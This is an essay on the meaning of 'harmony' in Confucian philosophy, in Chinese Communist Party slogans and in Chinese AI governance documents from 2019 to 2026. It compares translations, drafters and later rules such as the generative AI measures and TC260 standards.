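# Harmony as a principle in Chinese official AI governance documents

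## What does "harmony" mean in Chinese philosophy and in Chinese politics?

The first of China's national principles for governing artificial intelligence is "harmony and friendliness" (和谐友好). An expert committee under the Ministry of Science and Technology published the eight principles in June 2019 as the "Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence". The Beijing AI Principles, which a research institute in the capital had released a few weeks earlier, also use the word harmony (和谐, *hexie*). Some readers trace it to Confucius, some to the Communist Party, and others take it as a general expression of goodwill. The disagreement is understandable, because *hexie* is an everyday modern word that also has a long history in philosophy and a shorter, more contentious one as a political slogan.

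### The classical idea

The older word is the single character 和 (*he*). Chenyang Li's *The Philosophy of Harmony in Classical Confucianism* (2008) traces one of the earliest formulations of the idea to Shi Bo, a scholar-minister of the late Western Zhou period (1046–771 BCE), who praised the ancient kings for harmonizing the five flavours. The idea therefore predates Confucius (551–479 BCE). Cooking and music remained the usual ways of explaining it.

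The best-known explanation of harmony is in the *Zuozhuan*, a chronicle that became one of the Confucian classics. The duke of Qi remarks that one of his courtiers is the only man in harmony with him. His minister Yan Ying replies that the courtier is merely the same as the duke, and the duke asks what the difference is. Yan Ying answers that harmony is like a soup. The cook uses water, fire, vinegar, sauce, salt and plum to prepare fish and meat, adding whatever is lacking and reducing whatever is excessive. Yan Ying then applies this to government. When the ruler approves of something with a fault, the minister points out the fault so that the decision becomes sound, and when the ruler rejects something with merit, the minister points out the merit. The courtier just says yes when the duke says yes and no when the duke says no, which Yan Ying compares to seasoning water with more water.

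Yan Ying compares harmony to a soup, in which the vinegar has to stay sour because an ingredient that tasted like all the others could not correct them. Harmony in this sense requires differences that remain after the parts have come together. It also requires room for a minister to disagree with a ruler. On Yan Ying's account, a minister produces harmony by objecting, which a courtier who always agrees fails to do.

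The *Analects*, the collection of Confucius's sayings, draws the contrast in one line (13.23). The gentleman (*junzi*, a morally cultivated person) harmonizes without seeking sameness (同, *tong*), while the petty person seeks sameness without harmonizing. Chinese speakers still use a four-character phrase from the first half of the line, 和而不同, "harmony without sameness". Another famous phrase, 和为贵, "harmony is precious", comes from *Analects* 1.12, where, as Li points out, the disciple You Ruo is talking about what ritual is for. Quoted alone, "harmony is precious" can be read as advice to avoid quarrels. Line 13.23 is much harder to use that way, so it matters which of the two a modern speaker quotes.

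In Li's general account, drawn from these and other classics, harmony describes how the world works and prescribes how people should act. It is relational, in that things flourish through mutual support, and it can exist within one person, in a family, in a state, between peoples, or between humanity and nature. Different elements in "creative tension" generate the energy that sustains harmony, so it is not "perfect agreement." Li adds that monopoly and hegemony are contrary to its spirit.

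Pak-Hang Wong (2011) reaches a similar view in *Dao, Harmony and Personhood*, which develops a Confucian ethics of technology. Wong starts from four features identified by the philosopher Kam-por Yu: harmony is not complete agreement, it is not unprincipled compromise, it balances one thing with another, and it combines acceptance with rejection. Yan Ying's minister illustrates the last feature by keeping what is acceptable in a bad proposal and objecting to what is wrong in a good one. Unprincipled compromise fails because it stops people and things from performing their proper roles, which Wong regards as a kind of suppression. Wong also draws on an earlier article by Li, *The Confucian Ideal of Harmony* (2006), to argue that harmony needs "continuous negotiation and adjustment" because concrete situations seldom stay fixed. Wong concludes that harmony is better understood as a process,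 harmonization, than as a state that a society reaches and then keeps.

This is not a liberal theory of free speech. The parties to Confucian harmony hold roles, many of them unequal, such as ruler and minister, father and son, or husband and wife. Yan Ying's minister improves the ruler's decision, but the ruler still decides. *Soup, Harmony, and Disagreement* (2020) examines whether the ideal can suit a society whose members hold different views of the good life, and concludes that harmony and freedom can support each other, though conflict between them is always possible. Li also concedes that Chinese rulers from ancient times to the present have often suppressed individuals for the sake of the state in the name of social harmony. The classical texts provide grounds for criticizing that practice, but they evidently did not prevent it.

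Modern Chinese usually adds a second character, 谐 (*xie*), to make *hexie*. Hine and Floridi (2022), in *Artificial intelligence with American values and Chinese characteristics*, see a hint of political meaning in 谐 because it combines the elements for "speech" and "all", which to them implies that expressed opinions must agree. This is weak evidence, because the "all" element mainly indicates the character's sound, as the "grain" element does in 和, and few speakers take a word apart this way when they use it. The Party's use of the word is a better guide to its political meaning.

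### The political word

Public figures in China were praising harmony well before it became a slogan. A Hoover Institution article quotes a speech from October 1989, a few months after the army's crackdown in Beijing, that called for "harmony" among people and between society and nature. According to China Daily's *Harmonious society* (2010), the slogan dates from September 2004, when the Party's Central Committee listed building a "socialist harmonious society" among the five governing capabilities it wanted to strengthen. China Media Project's *Harmonious Society*, an entry in a dictionary of Party language, attributes the timing to rising discontent. Two decades of fast growth had brought inequality and environmental damage, and the leadership worried about their effect on the regime's legitimacy.

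Hu Jintao, then the Party's general secretary, gave the slogan its content in a speech to provincial and ministerial leaders on 19 February 2005. Hu (2005), in *在省部级主要领导干部提高构建社会主义和谐社会能力专题研讨班上的讲话*, named six features of a harmonious society:

- democracy and the rule of law
- fairness and justice
- honesty and friendship
- vitality
- stability and order
- harmony between people and nature

Much of the speech concerns practical grievances. Hu told officials to deal with the harm caused by land seizures, urban demolition and the restructuring of state firms. He also told them to narrow income gaps and extend social security, and he wanted wider channels for public opinion to reach decision-makers.

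Hu said that a harmonious society still has "contradictions", the Marxist term for clashes of interest, and that it advances by handling them well. This is quite close to Wong's continuous adjustment, but Hu differs on what happens to the elements that do not fit. He spoke of steadily removing "disharmonious factors" (不和谐因素) and adding harmonious ones, and said that without social stability there could be no talk of a harmonious society. Officials were to guide people to voice their demands rationally and lawfully, and to prevent "mass incidents", the official term for protests and riots. In Yan Ying's account, the cook corrects one strong flavour with another and the minister corrects the duke. In Hu's version the Party does the correcting, and the speech mentions no one whose job is to correct the Party's leaders.

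In October 2006 the Central Committee's Sixth Plenum passed a long resolution endorsing social harmony (Miller, 2007, *Hu Jintao and the Sixth Plenum*). The resolution declared social harmony an essential attribute of "socialism with Chinese characteristics" (Chinese text in *CCP Resolution on Major Issues*, 2006, US Congressional-Executive Commission on China, CECC), which put the word close to the centre of the Party's doctrine. A large propaganda effort followed. Later that month, CECC reported, the Politburo member Li Changchun told a meeting of journalists that publicizing the spirit of the plenum was the news media's "foremost duty".

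Critics had doubts from the start. In October 2004, China Brief's *Socialism with a Harmonious Face* argued that Hu cared much more about strengthening the Party's hold on power than about pluralism. Inside China, the social scientist Dang complained in *在中国建立和谐社会的可能性* ("The possibility of building a harmonious society in China") that the official political vocabulary hardly defined the term. Dang proposed defining it as a society that settles conflicts of interest through law and morality, with the law made by democratic politics. Dang wrote that every society has conflicts and cracks, and that a harmonious one is possible only if it is plural. This view is closer to Yan Ying's than most official usage is, although Dang reached it through Adam Smith.

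Censors kept deleting posts while the leadership praised harmony, and internet users began to say that a deleted post had "been harmonized" (被和谐, *bei hexie*). When that phrase became too obvious, they could write "river crab" (河蟹), which sounds almost the same. China Media Project judges that the slogan has become synonymous with suppressing people's voices in the name of social order. For many Chinese readers, the word therefore has an irony that its English translation lacks.

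The slogan faded after Hu left office, but the word kept its place in the Party's vocabulary. The core socialist values, which the Party has promoted since its congress of 2012, number twelve. Xi (2014), in *青年要自觉践行社会主义核心价值观*, a speech to students and staff at Peking University, sorted them into three levels:

| Level | Values |
|---|---|
| The state | prosperity, democracy, civility, harmony |
| Society | freedom, equality, justice, the rule of law |
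| The citizen | patriotism, dedication, integrity, friendliness |

The four state values appear in the same order in the 2006 resolution, where they describe the modern socialist country the Party meant to build. Harmony thus came into the new list from the vocabulary of Hu's time.

The Confucian and Party uses of harmony are connected, because the Party borrowed openly from the classics. Hu's 2005 speech, which defined the slogan "harmonious society", traces the idea from Confucius and "harmony is precious" through Mozi, Mencius and the *Book of Rites*. It then turns to Europe, citing Fourier's essay on universal harmony, Robert Owen's settlement of New Harmony in Indiana, and a book by the German communist Wilhelm Weitling that Marx admired. Hu said the old Chinese visions could never have come true under class oppression, so the speech treats Confucius as a forerunner and Marx as the authority.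 It also omits *Analects* 13.23, the classical line that protects difference.

Xi Jinping, Hu's successor, put it back. At Peking University he said that the core values must draw nourishment from traditional culture, and he cited "harmony without sameness" among many other sayings. About five weeks earlier, in March 2014, he had quoted Yan Ying's soup at UNESCO in Paris, including the question "Who can eat the soup with nothing but water in it?", to argue that the world's civilizations should differ and live together (Xi, 2014, *Speech by H.E. Xi Jinping President of the People's Republic of China*). He left out the lines about the ruler and the minister. Those lines had little to do with his theme, so the omission does not prove a motive, but it moves the idea from disagreement inside a government to diversity among nations. Xi also used the phrase outside foreign affairs. That May, *Xi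 Jinping's Speech at the Chinese People's Association for Friendship* (Xi, 2014) described "harmony amidst diversity" as the social vision of Chinese culture.

By 2019, a drafter of AI principles could have come across the word *hexie* in a Confucian text, the Party's list of values or ordinary speech, and Yan Ying's comparison of harmony to soup in a speech by the head of state. A classical term or image in an official document is therefore weak evidence that its drafter had read the classics.

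### The kinds of document involved

The Chinese AI documents that mention harmony, or might be expected to, differ a good deal in force. Expert principles, such as those of 2019, state what AI developers and users should aim for but have no legal force. The Beijing AI Principles are one step further from the state because a research institute issued them.

Rules from ministries and from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, bind companies. The authorities usually publish a draft for comment first. Hine and Floridi discuss one such draft, from August 2021, which barred providers from using recommendation algorithms to upset social order. A later rule requires providers of generative AI to follow the core socialist values.

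Technical guidelines and standards turn general aims into risk categories, tests and engineering measures. Most are voluntary, but a company that wants a regulator's approval has good reason to follow them. Diplomatic statements are written for other governments and set out the position China wants to take abroad. Their wording is chosen partly for how it will sound in translation, and they place no duties on Chinese firms.

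The government's development plans, beginning with the State Council's national AI plan of 2017, underlie all of these. They are mostly about industry and research, but they show how official wording spreads. Hine and Floridi compared local AI plans with a national action plan of 2017 and found more than 400 substantial matches, from stock ideological phrases to whole copied passages. They suspect that some of the local plans were perfunctory, written to show loyalty to the Party. A word may recur across Chinese policy documents because it was copied, so counting its appearances reveals little about how much thought anyone gave it.

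## What do the two 2019 documents say about harmony?

The first of the 2019 Governance Principles has the heading 和谐友好, "harmony and friendliness", followed by one sentence of about seventy characters. The subject of that sentence in the Chinese text is 人工智能发展, "the development of AI", so its duties apply to the people who develop AI, not to the machines.

Two English versions came out on 17 June 2019, the day of publication. The expert committee published the official one, *Governance Principles for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2019), under its own English name, the National Governance Committee for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence. DigiChina, a project that translates Chinese technology policy, published the other, *Translation* (2019).

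| Chinese | Literal meaning | Official English | DigiChina |
|---|---|---|---|
| 和谐友好 | harmony, friendliness | Harmony and Human-friendly | Harmony and friendliness |
| 增进人类共同福祉 | increase humanity's common well-being | promote the well-being of humankind | enhancing the common well-being of humanity |
| 符合人类的价值观和伦理道德 | conform to human values and ethics | conform to human values and ethical principles | conform to human values, ethics, and morality |
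| 促进人机和谐 | promote human-machine harmony | promote human-machine harmony | promote human-machine harmony |
| 服务人类文明进步 | serve the progress of human civilization | serve the progress of human civilization | serve the progress of human civilization |
| 保障社会安全 | safeguard the security of society | ensuring social security | safeguarding societal security |
| 尊重人类权益 | respect humanity's rights and interests | respecting human rights | respecting human rights |
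| 避免误用，禁止滥用、恶用 | avoid misuse, prohibit abuse and malicious use | prevent misuse, abuse and evil use | avoid misuse, and prohibit abuse and malicious application |

### The first principle, clause by clause

The sentence first states the goal of AI development as the common well-being of humanity. The official English version omits "common" (共同) and so loses the suggestion that the benefits should reach people generally.

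The committee lists human-machine harmony between conformity with human values and service to civilization. It did not say whose values developers should follow when people disagree, although in the classical texts harmony starts from disagreement. It also did not define human-machine harmony, which could mean that people find machines easy to work with, that machines do not harm or displace people, or that the two live side by side as different kinds of being. The preamble has a separate term, 人机协同 ("human-machine coordination"), for people and machines working together, so the drafters may have wanted harmony to mean something broader.

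The end of the sentence makes the security of society and respect for people's rights and interests preconditions (前提) of AI development. Under the principles, developers should also avoid 误用, which suggests using something wrongly or by mistake, and prohibit 滥用 (abuse) and 恶用 (use with bad intent). The principles have no legal force, so "prohibit" expresses only an aim.

The word 人类, "humanity", occurs four times in the sentence, with well-being, values, civilization and rights. The word for machine occurs once, as the second half of 人机. This wording gives people no obligations to machines, and harmony seems to mean AI that serves people and does not harm them. That is hard to distinguish from the human-centred principles that companies and governments elsewhere had been publishing.

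The other seven principles deal with fairness, inclusion, privacy, safety, responsibility, collaboration and agile governance, and none of them contains 和谐. The word 友好 appears again in the third principle, as part of 环境友好, "environmentally friendly". The committee mentioned the environment there and in the preamble, but did not mention nature under harmony. The omission is a little surprising, because harmony between people and nature was one of the six features of Hu Jintao's harmonious society.

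### What changes in English

"Human-friendly" in the official heading makes friendliness something AI must show to people rather than something mutual, so the heading fits the body of the principle quite well. DigiChina's plainer "friendliness" may remind readers of the core socialist values, whose English versions include both harmony and friendliness. The Chinese terms match only partly. The Party's value is 友善, a virtue of individual citizens, whereas the committee wrote 友好, which is also the usual word for friendly relations between countries.

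The translation of 人类权益 matters more. Both translations have "human rights", but the standard Chinese term for human rights is 人权, which the committee did not use. 权益 combines rights (权利) with interests (利益), and in the next principle both translate the 权益 of stakeholders as "rights and interests".

The Chinese text of the first principle is vaguer than the English, which will probably make readers think of the claims that individuals hold against a state under international law. It is vaguer because 人类 means humanity as a whole and because officials can trade interests off against each other more easily than rights. The committee endorsed the phrase "human rights" in English, so foreign governments can fairly quote it back to the committee, but the English does not prove that the Chinese principle invokes human rights.

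The official English also departs from the Chinese in ways that seem meant for foreign readers. The Chinese preamble mentions economic, social and ecological sustainability, and the English turns this into support for the UN's sustainable development goals. The English also adds "as much as possible" to the second principle's instruction that developers eliminate bias and discrimination. "Social security", for 社会安全, is probably just an unlucky choice, since most English speakers associate it with pensions. DigiChina's translation is closer to the Chinese throughout the first principle, except on human rights.

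### Who drafted it, and why harmony comes first

New America's *Translation* (2019), which includes the DigiChina text and an introduction, lists seven committee members. The chairman was Xue Lan, dean of Schwarzman College at Tsinghua University. Four others came from universities and research institutes: Li Renhan (Shanghai University), Huang Tiejun (Peking University), Gao Qiqi (East China University of Political Science and Law) and Zeng Yi (Chinese Academy of Sciences), who publishes in English as Yi Zeng. The other two came from industry: Zhou Bowen of the online retailer JD.com and Yin Qi of the facial-recognition company Megvii.

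Xue dated the committee's creation to March 2019, while Liu (2019) put it in February in *China issues 8 principles for AI governance*, a report for the state broadcaster CGTN. Either way, the members had only a few months to work. According to the notice that accompanied the Chinese text, they collected suggestions online, held repeated expert discussions and sought opinions from many sides. Zhang (2019) gave much the same account in *New principles in place for future AI growth*, published in China Daily. New America noted that the investor and AI scientist Kai-Fu Lee had reportedly sent written recommendations for the first meeting.

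Harmony comes first in the list of principles, but the notice gives no reason for the order. The committee presented responsibility, not harmony, as the theme of the whole document, which is subtitled "Developing Responsible Artificial Intelligence". The notice does not credit any of the principles to an individual.

The members who spoke to the press did little to explain harmony. In China Daily's *Principles set to regulate AI research, applications* (2019), Xue talked about data privacy, machine ethics, safety and deepfakes (AI-manipulated videos). Xue told Liu that lax regulation did not explain China's fast progress in AI. Li told China Daily that AI was "not as uncontrollable or mystical as some people think" and that regulators should leave room for exploration.

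Huang later co-authored a survey of Chinese work on AI ethics, *Ethical Principles and Governance Technology Development of AI in China* (Wu, Huang and Gong, 2020). The survey introduced both of the 2019 documents, then listed the principles that AI proposals commonly share: security and privacy, safety and reliability, transparency, accountability, and fairness. It matched these with engineering techniques but did not discuss harmony. A survey of shared principles may naturally omit distinctive ones, but a reader could finish this one without learning that China's national principles begin with harmony.

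Zeng came closest to explaining why a drafter might prefer harmony to human-centredness. He told Liu that many companies were developing human-centric AI, whereas China wanted to promote "harmony between the human and ecology". But this describes the principle poorly, because the principle leaves out ecology and has humanity at its centre. The remark fits Zeng's own research much better. On his website, in BrainCog's *Research Interests*, he gives his goal as building AI that can "live in harmony with human and ecology".

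### The Beijing AI Principles

Zeng was also the lead drafter of the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2019). The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence released them with the endorsement of Tsinghua, Peking University, two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and an industry league that included Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent.

Sources disagree about when the principles were released. The principles' own web page gives 25 May 2019. Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for intl cooperation* (2019), a report dated 27 May, states that the sponsors unveiled them on Saturday, which was the 25th. New America gives 28 May. Wu and colleagues cite the academy's web page as updated on the 28th, so the principles were most likely unveiled at a ceremony on the 25th and posted online three days later.

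The Beijing AI Principles list fifteen principles: seven on research and development, three on use and five on governance. Harmony appears once, in the heading of the twelfth principle, "Harmony and Cooperation", which is in the governance group. The text below that heading calls for cooperation across disciplines, sectors, organizations and regions to avoid a "malicious AI race", share experience of governing AI, and cope jointly with AI's effects "with the philosophy of 'Optimizing Symbiosis'".

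This harmony is among institutions and countries. Zeng likewise told Xinhua that he hoped organizations, institutions and countries would cooperate "to achieve harmony and optimal symbiosis". Only the phrase "Optimizing Symbiosis" suggests anything wider, and the principles do not explain it.

### Zeng's "optimizing symbiosis"

Danit Gal, a technology adviser to a United Nations panel on digital cooperation, reported Zeng's explanation of the phrase in an essay for the innovation foundation Nesta. According to Gal, the phrase refers to harmony in Chinese philosophy, in which all forms of life evolve together without competing, and the idea is especially relevant to relations between humans and machines. Gal saw "human-machine harmony" in the June principles as a more direct statement of the same idea, and called it unique among human-centred approaches to AI ethics.

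Zeng had been working on the idea before either document existed. *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* (Zeng, Lu and Huangfu, December 2018) compared 27 sets of AI principles from around the world. One was the Harmonious Artificial Intelligence Principles, which the paper credits to a "HAIP Initiative" with a web address at Zeng's institute. In the comparison, this set touched on eight of ten general topics but went into little detail.

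The paper ends by recommending a move "From Human-centered to Harmonious Principle Design". Zeng and colleagues argued that existing proposals concentrated on benefits to humans and neglected how human society would change. They said designers should instead consider "both human and future AI as cognitive living systems". A research centre under the Ministry of Science and Technology supported the study, so Zeng's idea of harmonious AI was connected to the ministry before the ministry set up the expert committee.

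The 2018 paper bases its argument on what AI may become and does not mention Confucius. Zeng made the Confucian connection explicit in slides from November 2020, *Building Ethical AI for the Human-AI Symbiotic Society*, which trace "Harmony (optimizing symbiosis)" to Confucian harmony. The slides quote 和衷共济, roughly "pulling together in the same boat", and attribute it to the *Book of Documents*, a Confucian classic. They extend harmony from the self, the family and governments to races and countries, and then to humans and AI. Zeng also placed harmony alongside the Japanese idea of *wa* and the African philosophy of Ubuntu, and added "Be in Harmony, yet be different!", which echoes *Analects* 13.23.

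The slides support Gal's report of what Zeng meant, but they are weaker evidence about the drafting in 2019, because Zeng may have traced the idea to Confucianism only afterwards. They also list his vision separately from the two official texts, so he does not seem to have regarded either text as a full statement of harmonious AI. One slide, which sorts visions of AI into schools of thought, gives "Harmonious AI" and "AI for Optimizing Symbiosis" as one entry. It places the abbreviations NGCNAI and BAIP, which evidently stand for the national committee and the Beijing AI Principles, under another entry, "AI for Sustainable Development".

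His later *Principles on Symbiosis for Natural Life and Living AI* (Zeng, Lu and Sun, 2023) gives a fuller statement. It describes an imagined society of at least nine forms of life, including humans, animals, plants, digital copies of humans and superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in every cognitive ability. It treats superintelligence as alive, along with artificial general intelligence (AGI) that only equals people. Such AI would have to follow human morality and law, protect privacy and avoid harming people. In return, humans should respect the privacy of AI where this poses no actual challenge to human safety, and should not threaten the survival of AI as a group for their own benefit unless the AI poses an extreme risk to human existence.

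Harmony here places obligations on both people and AI, unlike in the first national principle. Zeng and colleagues' reasoning rests partly on human self-interest. They warn that if people cannot live in harmony with existing life, a more intelligent form of life is less likely to live in harmony with humans.

Zeng went further in a later set of slides, *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, writing that aligning AI with human values is "not enough" because human values must also adapt to a symbiotic society. He offered the Confucian *junzi*, the Taoist sage and the Buddha as models for advanced AI, but still insisted that people should not give up meaningful control of AI. These ideas differ greatly from the national principle, which requires AI to conform to human values and does not mention changing them.

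Zeng sat on the expert committee. New America lists him as a member in June 2019, and his own list of posts, BrainCog's *Advisory and Working Groups*, dates his membership from that year. In the biography in Zeng, Lu and Sun's principles, he is "lead author and organizer" of the Beijing AI Principles but only "contributed" to the national ones. His earlier work makes it plausible that he brought the word to the committee, but no public record of the drafting shows that he did, and six other members had a say in the result.

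### One word, two relationships

The Beijing AI Principles cover much of what the national committee put under harmony, but under other headings. "For Humanity" requires research to conform to human values, "Do Good" calls for AI to advance human civilization, and "Use Wisely and Properly" deals with misuse and abuse. Conversely, the committee's seventh principle, on open collaboration, does not use the word harmony, but it calls for exchanges across disciplines, fields, regions and borders, which is nearly the list the Beijing AI Principles give under "Harmony and Cooperation".

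The two documents agree on much of the substance but apply the word "harmony" to different parts of it. The national principles use it for the relation between people and the machines that serve them, while the Beijing AI Principles use it for the relation among the institutions and countries that govern AI, which are supposed to cooperate instead of racing each other.

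## What happened to the word after 2019?

The word 和谐 stayed in use after 2019 but became less prominent. In 2021 the expert committee dropped harmony from its headings, and the main national AI documents since then have mostly put it in an opening clause or left it out. The exception is a 2022 Shenzhen law, which keeps "harmony and friendliness" as a principle.

### The 2021 Ethical Norms

The expert committee published the *Ethical Norms for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence* on 25 September 2021 to add detail to the 2019 Governance Principles. The document has six basic norms and eighteen specific ones for people who manage, develop, supply or use AI. It is guidance and carries no penalties.

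The first basic norm is headed "enhancing human well-being" (增进人类福祉). In 2019 well-being had been the first clause under the heading of harmony, but in 2021 the committee made well-being the heading and placed harmony under it. Under this norm, people are to be people-centred (以人为本), put the public interest first and "promote human-machine harmony and friendliness" (促进人机和谐友好). Livelihoods and sustainable development come after these. The new phrase combines the old heading with the old "human-machine harmony", and the committee again left it undefined.

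The committee was more definite about other parts of the old principle. The 2021 norm replaces the vaguer 权益 (rights and interests) of 2019 with 人权 (human rights). It also includes an instruction to observe "national or regional" ethics, which partly specifies whose values AI should follow.

和谐 also occurs in Article 1, where the stated purpose of the norms is to promote "fairness, justice, harmony and safety" (公平、公正、和谐、安全) and avoid problems such as bias and leaks of personal information. The article does not mention machines as a party to this harmony, which seems to be a general social good.

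None of the eighteen specific norms uses the word "harmony", and the committee wrote no article on it, whereas the 2019 clause on misuse grew into two. Under Article 19, users should learn what a product is suited to and respect people who do not want to use AI. Article 20 prohibits illegal and harmful uses. The passage that comes closest to describing good relations with a machine gives people the right to refuse an AI service, leave an interaction or stop a system at any time, but the committee put it under "controllable and trustworthy".

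Article 63 of Shenzhen's AI industry regulation, *深圳经济特区人工智能产业促进条例* (2022), returns to the 2019 wording and adopts all eight principles in their original order, with 和谐友好 first. Harmony has been a principle of binding law in Shenzhen since the regulation took effect on 1 November 2022.

Harmony has little effect of its own in the regulation, which does not explain the principle or attach a duty to it. The enforceable part is Article 72, which bans products that endanger national security or the public interest, invade privacy, harm health, discriminate between users or exploit consumers through pricing algorithms. An official could call any of these disharmonious but would not need the word to impose a penalty.

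### The 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023 as China's proposal to other governments. In the Chinese text, its first recommendation reuses much of the first 2019 principle.

| First principle, 2019 | Initiative, 2023 |
|---|---|
| 和谐友好 (harmony and friendliness) | 坚持"以人为本"理念 (uphold the idea of "people-centred") |
| 以增进人类共同福祉为目标 (with the goal of increasing humanity's common well-being) | the same words |
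| 符合人类的价值观和伦理道德 (conform to human values and ethics) | no equivalent in this sentence; the third recommendation covers common values |
| 促进人机和谐 (promote human-machine harmony) | no equivalent |
| 服务人类文明进步 (serve the progress of human civilization) | 朝着有利于人类文明进步的方向发展 (develop in a direction that benefits the progress of human civilization) |
| 以保障社会安全、尊重人类权益为前提 (on the premise of safeguarding the security of society and respecting humanity's rights and interests) | the same words |
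| 避免误用，禁止滥用、恶用 (avoid misuse, prohibit abuse and malicious use) | no equivalent in this sentence; the third recommendation covers abuse by terrorists and criminals |

The two identical phrases are twelve and sixteen characters long, so the drafters almost certainly worked from the 2019 sentence or from a text derived from it. They kept or moved nearly everything in the 2019 sentence, and harmony is the only idea they dropped altogether. The word 和谐 does not appear anywhere in the Initiative.

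The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' official English version, *Global AI Governance Initiative*, does not use "harmony" either. It translates 尊重人类权益 as respecting "the rights and interests of humanity", where the official English of 2019 had "human rights". The Chinese wording had not changed, so a foreign reader who compared only the English versions would see a retreat on human rights that is not in the Chinese.

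The rest of the Initiative covers some of what the Beijing AI Principles called harmony. It calls for dialogue and consensus among countries and opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development. It also insists on national sovereignty, which makes it more assertive than the Beijing text. The first recommendation drops harmony and adds climate change and biodiversity.

The drafters did not explain the change. "People-centred" is easier to translate, and other governments already used similar language, both good reasons to use it in a diplomatic text. A deliberate move away from Hu Jintao's vocabulary is a less convincing explanation, because 以人为本 was itself a prominent slogan of the Hu years. The 2021 norms, written for a domestic audience, had also put people-centredness ahead of harmony two years earlier.

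Harmony did not return to the headings of later diplomatic texts. The five headings of the Shanghai Declaration of July 2024 cover development, safety, governance, public participation and social well-being. The Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 sets out six principles, beginning with AI "for good and for the people" and respect for sovereignty.

### The route through core socialist values

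Harmony has a more practical effect through a binding national rule that covers it indirectly. In July 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other bodies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect that August. Article 4 requires those who provide or use such services to uphold the twelve core socialist values, which include harmony.

Article 4 lists content that services must not generate, rather than going through the values one by one. The prohibited content includes incitement to subvert the state, threats to national unity and social stability, ethnic hatred, pornography, and false and harmful information. A provider that finds illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the model by further training or other means, and report the matter to the authorities.

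Services that could influence public opinion or mobilize people must also pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator. The 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms already imposed both duties, according to the law firm Han Kun's *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026).

In February 2024, the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, issued a technical document, TC260-003, that turned the general requirement into tests. The document lists 31 risks, and the first group is content that violates the core socialist values. The eight entries in that group closely follow the prohibitions in Article 4, and none of them is a failure to promote harmony.

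The document requires providers to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Each check uses at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse. It may refuse no more than 5% of another set, which includes questions about China's political system, history and culture, so a provider cannot pass by making the model refuse every question on a sensitive subject.

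For a provider, upholding harmony mostly means keeping prohibited content out of training data and answers. The entry on the list closest to harmony is social stability, which Hu had called a condition of a harmonious society. A chatbot that helped people with opposed views understand each other would arguably serve harmony too, but this would earn no credit in the tests. The rule is therefore closer to what internet users meant by "being harmonized", which was being censored, than to Yan Ying's idea of harmony as a soup that combines different ingredients.

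### The ethics review measures

In August 2025 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and other bodies published draft rules on the ethics review of AI research and development. The translated draft, MIIT's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2025), uses "harmonious" in Article 1, which states the purpose of the rules, but harmony is not among the ethical principles in Article 3 or the review criteria in Article 15.

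The final measures follow the same pattern. Xinhua reported on 3 April that ten departments had issued them (*China issues guideline for AI ethics governance*, 2026). The Chinese text, reprinted by the Institute of Physics of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (中国科学院物理研究所), is dated 20 March. 和谐 occurs once, in Article 1, which says the measures aim to promote "fair, just, harmonious, safe and responsible innovation" (公平、公正、和谐、安全和负责任创新).

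English translators have read this phrase in two ways. In the translation of the draft, all the terms describe innovation, which should be "fair, just, harmonious, safe, and responsible". The unofficial translation of the final text in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) makes harmony a separate aim, alongside fairness, justice, safety and responsible innovation.

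The Chinese grammar allows both readings, but the history of the phrase favours the second. Its first four terms are the same four, in the same order, that Article 1 of the 2021 Ethical Norms lists as aims in their own right. "Responsible innovation" appears in Article 1 of the 2023 general rules on science ethics review, *科技伦理审查办法（试行）*, but that article does not mention harmony. The AI measures seem to combine the two formulas.

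The drafters probably put Article 3 together in a similar way. The general rules of 2023 have five principles: human well-being, respect for the right to life, fairness, reasonable control of risk, and openness. The final AI measures repeat these and add "protecting privacy and security" and "ensuring controllability and trustworthiness", both headings in the 2021 norms. If the drafters were collecting headings, they would not have found harmony among them, because the expert committee had already moved it into the body of a norm.

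Articles 3 and 15 shape the review. A project leader covered by the measures applies to the organization's ethics committee, or to an outside service centre, with a plan, a risk assessment and emergency measures. Under the ordinary procedure, at least five committee members meet to consider the application. They normally have 30 days to approve it, send it back for changes or reject it. In most cases, they must also check approved projects at least once a year. Certain high-risk projects need a second review by outside experts.

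Article 15 tells reviewers what to look at:

- human well-being, including whether the benefits justify the risks
- fairness, including the choice of training data
- controllability, including whether users can intervene in the system
- transparency
- traceable responsibility
- privacy

An applicant does not have to show that a project promotes harmony. A reviewer could cite Article 1, the purpose clause, when interpreting one of the criteria, but could not easily reject a project for disharmony alone. The measures have legal force, since Article 32 makes violations punishable under existing laws, such as those on cybersecurity and data protection.

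### The guidelines of 2026

TC260 published its *Ethics-Safety Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications 1.0* (TC260-005) on 19 May 2026. Contributors included Tsinghua University, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek, according to Jiang and Shi's *Guideline calls for human-centric AI* (2026). TC260 had issued a request for comments on 17 April, with a deadline of 26 April (Lexis China, *TC260 Seeks Comments on Ethical Security Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications 1.0*, 2026). The guideline is a voluntary reference and creates no new rules, as SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, notes in *SAC/TC260(Cybersecurity) Publishes Reference AI Ethics-Safety Guidelines* (2026).

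None of the nine principles in TC260-005 has harmony in its heading. TC260 lists them in its summary, which SESEC published in English as *Translation of Official Interpretation of TC260-005 Ethics-Safety Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2026). The first seven match Article 3 of the ethics review measures, in the same order. The last two, on agile co-governance and inclusive sharing, resemble the eighth and third of the 2019 Governance Principles. TC260 could therefore draw on the 2019 list, but it did not take the first principle, on harmony.

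TC260's broader *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which builds on versions from 2024 and 2025, is similar. Its preface adopts "people-centred" and "AI for good" as guiding ideas. The framework's five principles concern safety, risk, coordination, international cooperation and preventing loss of control.
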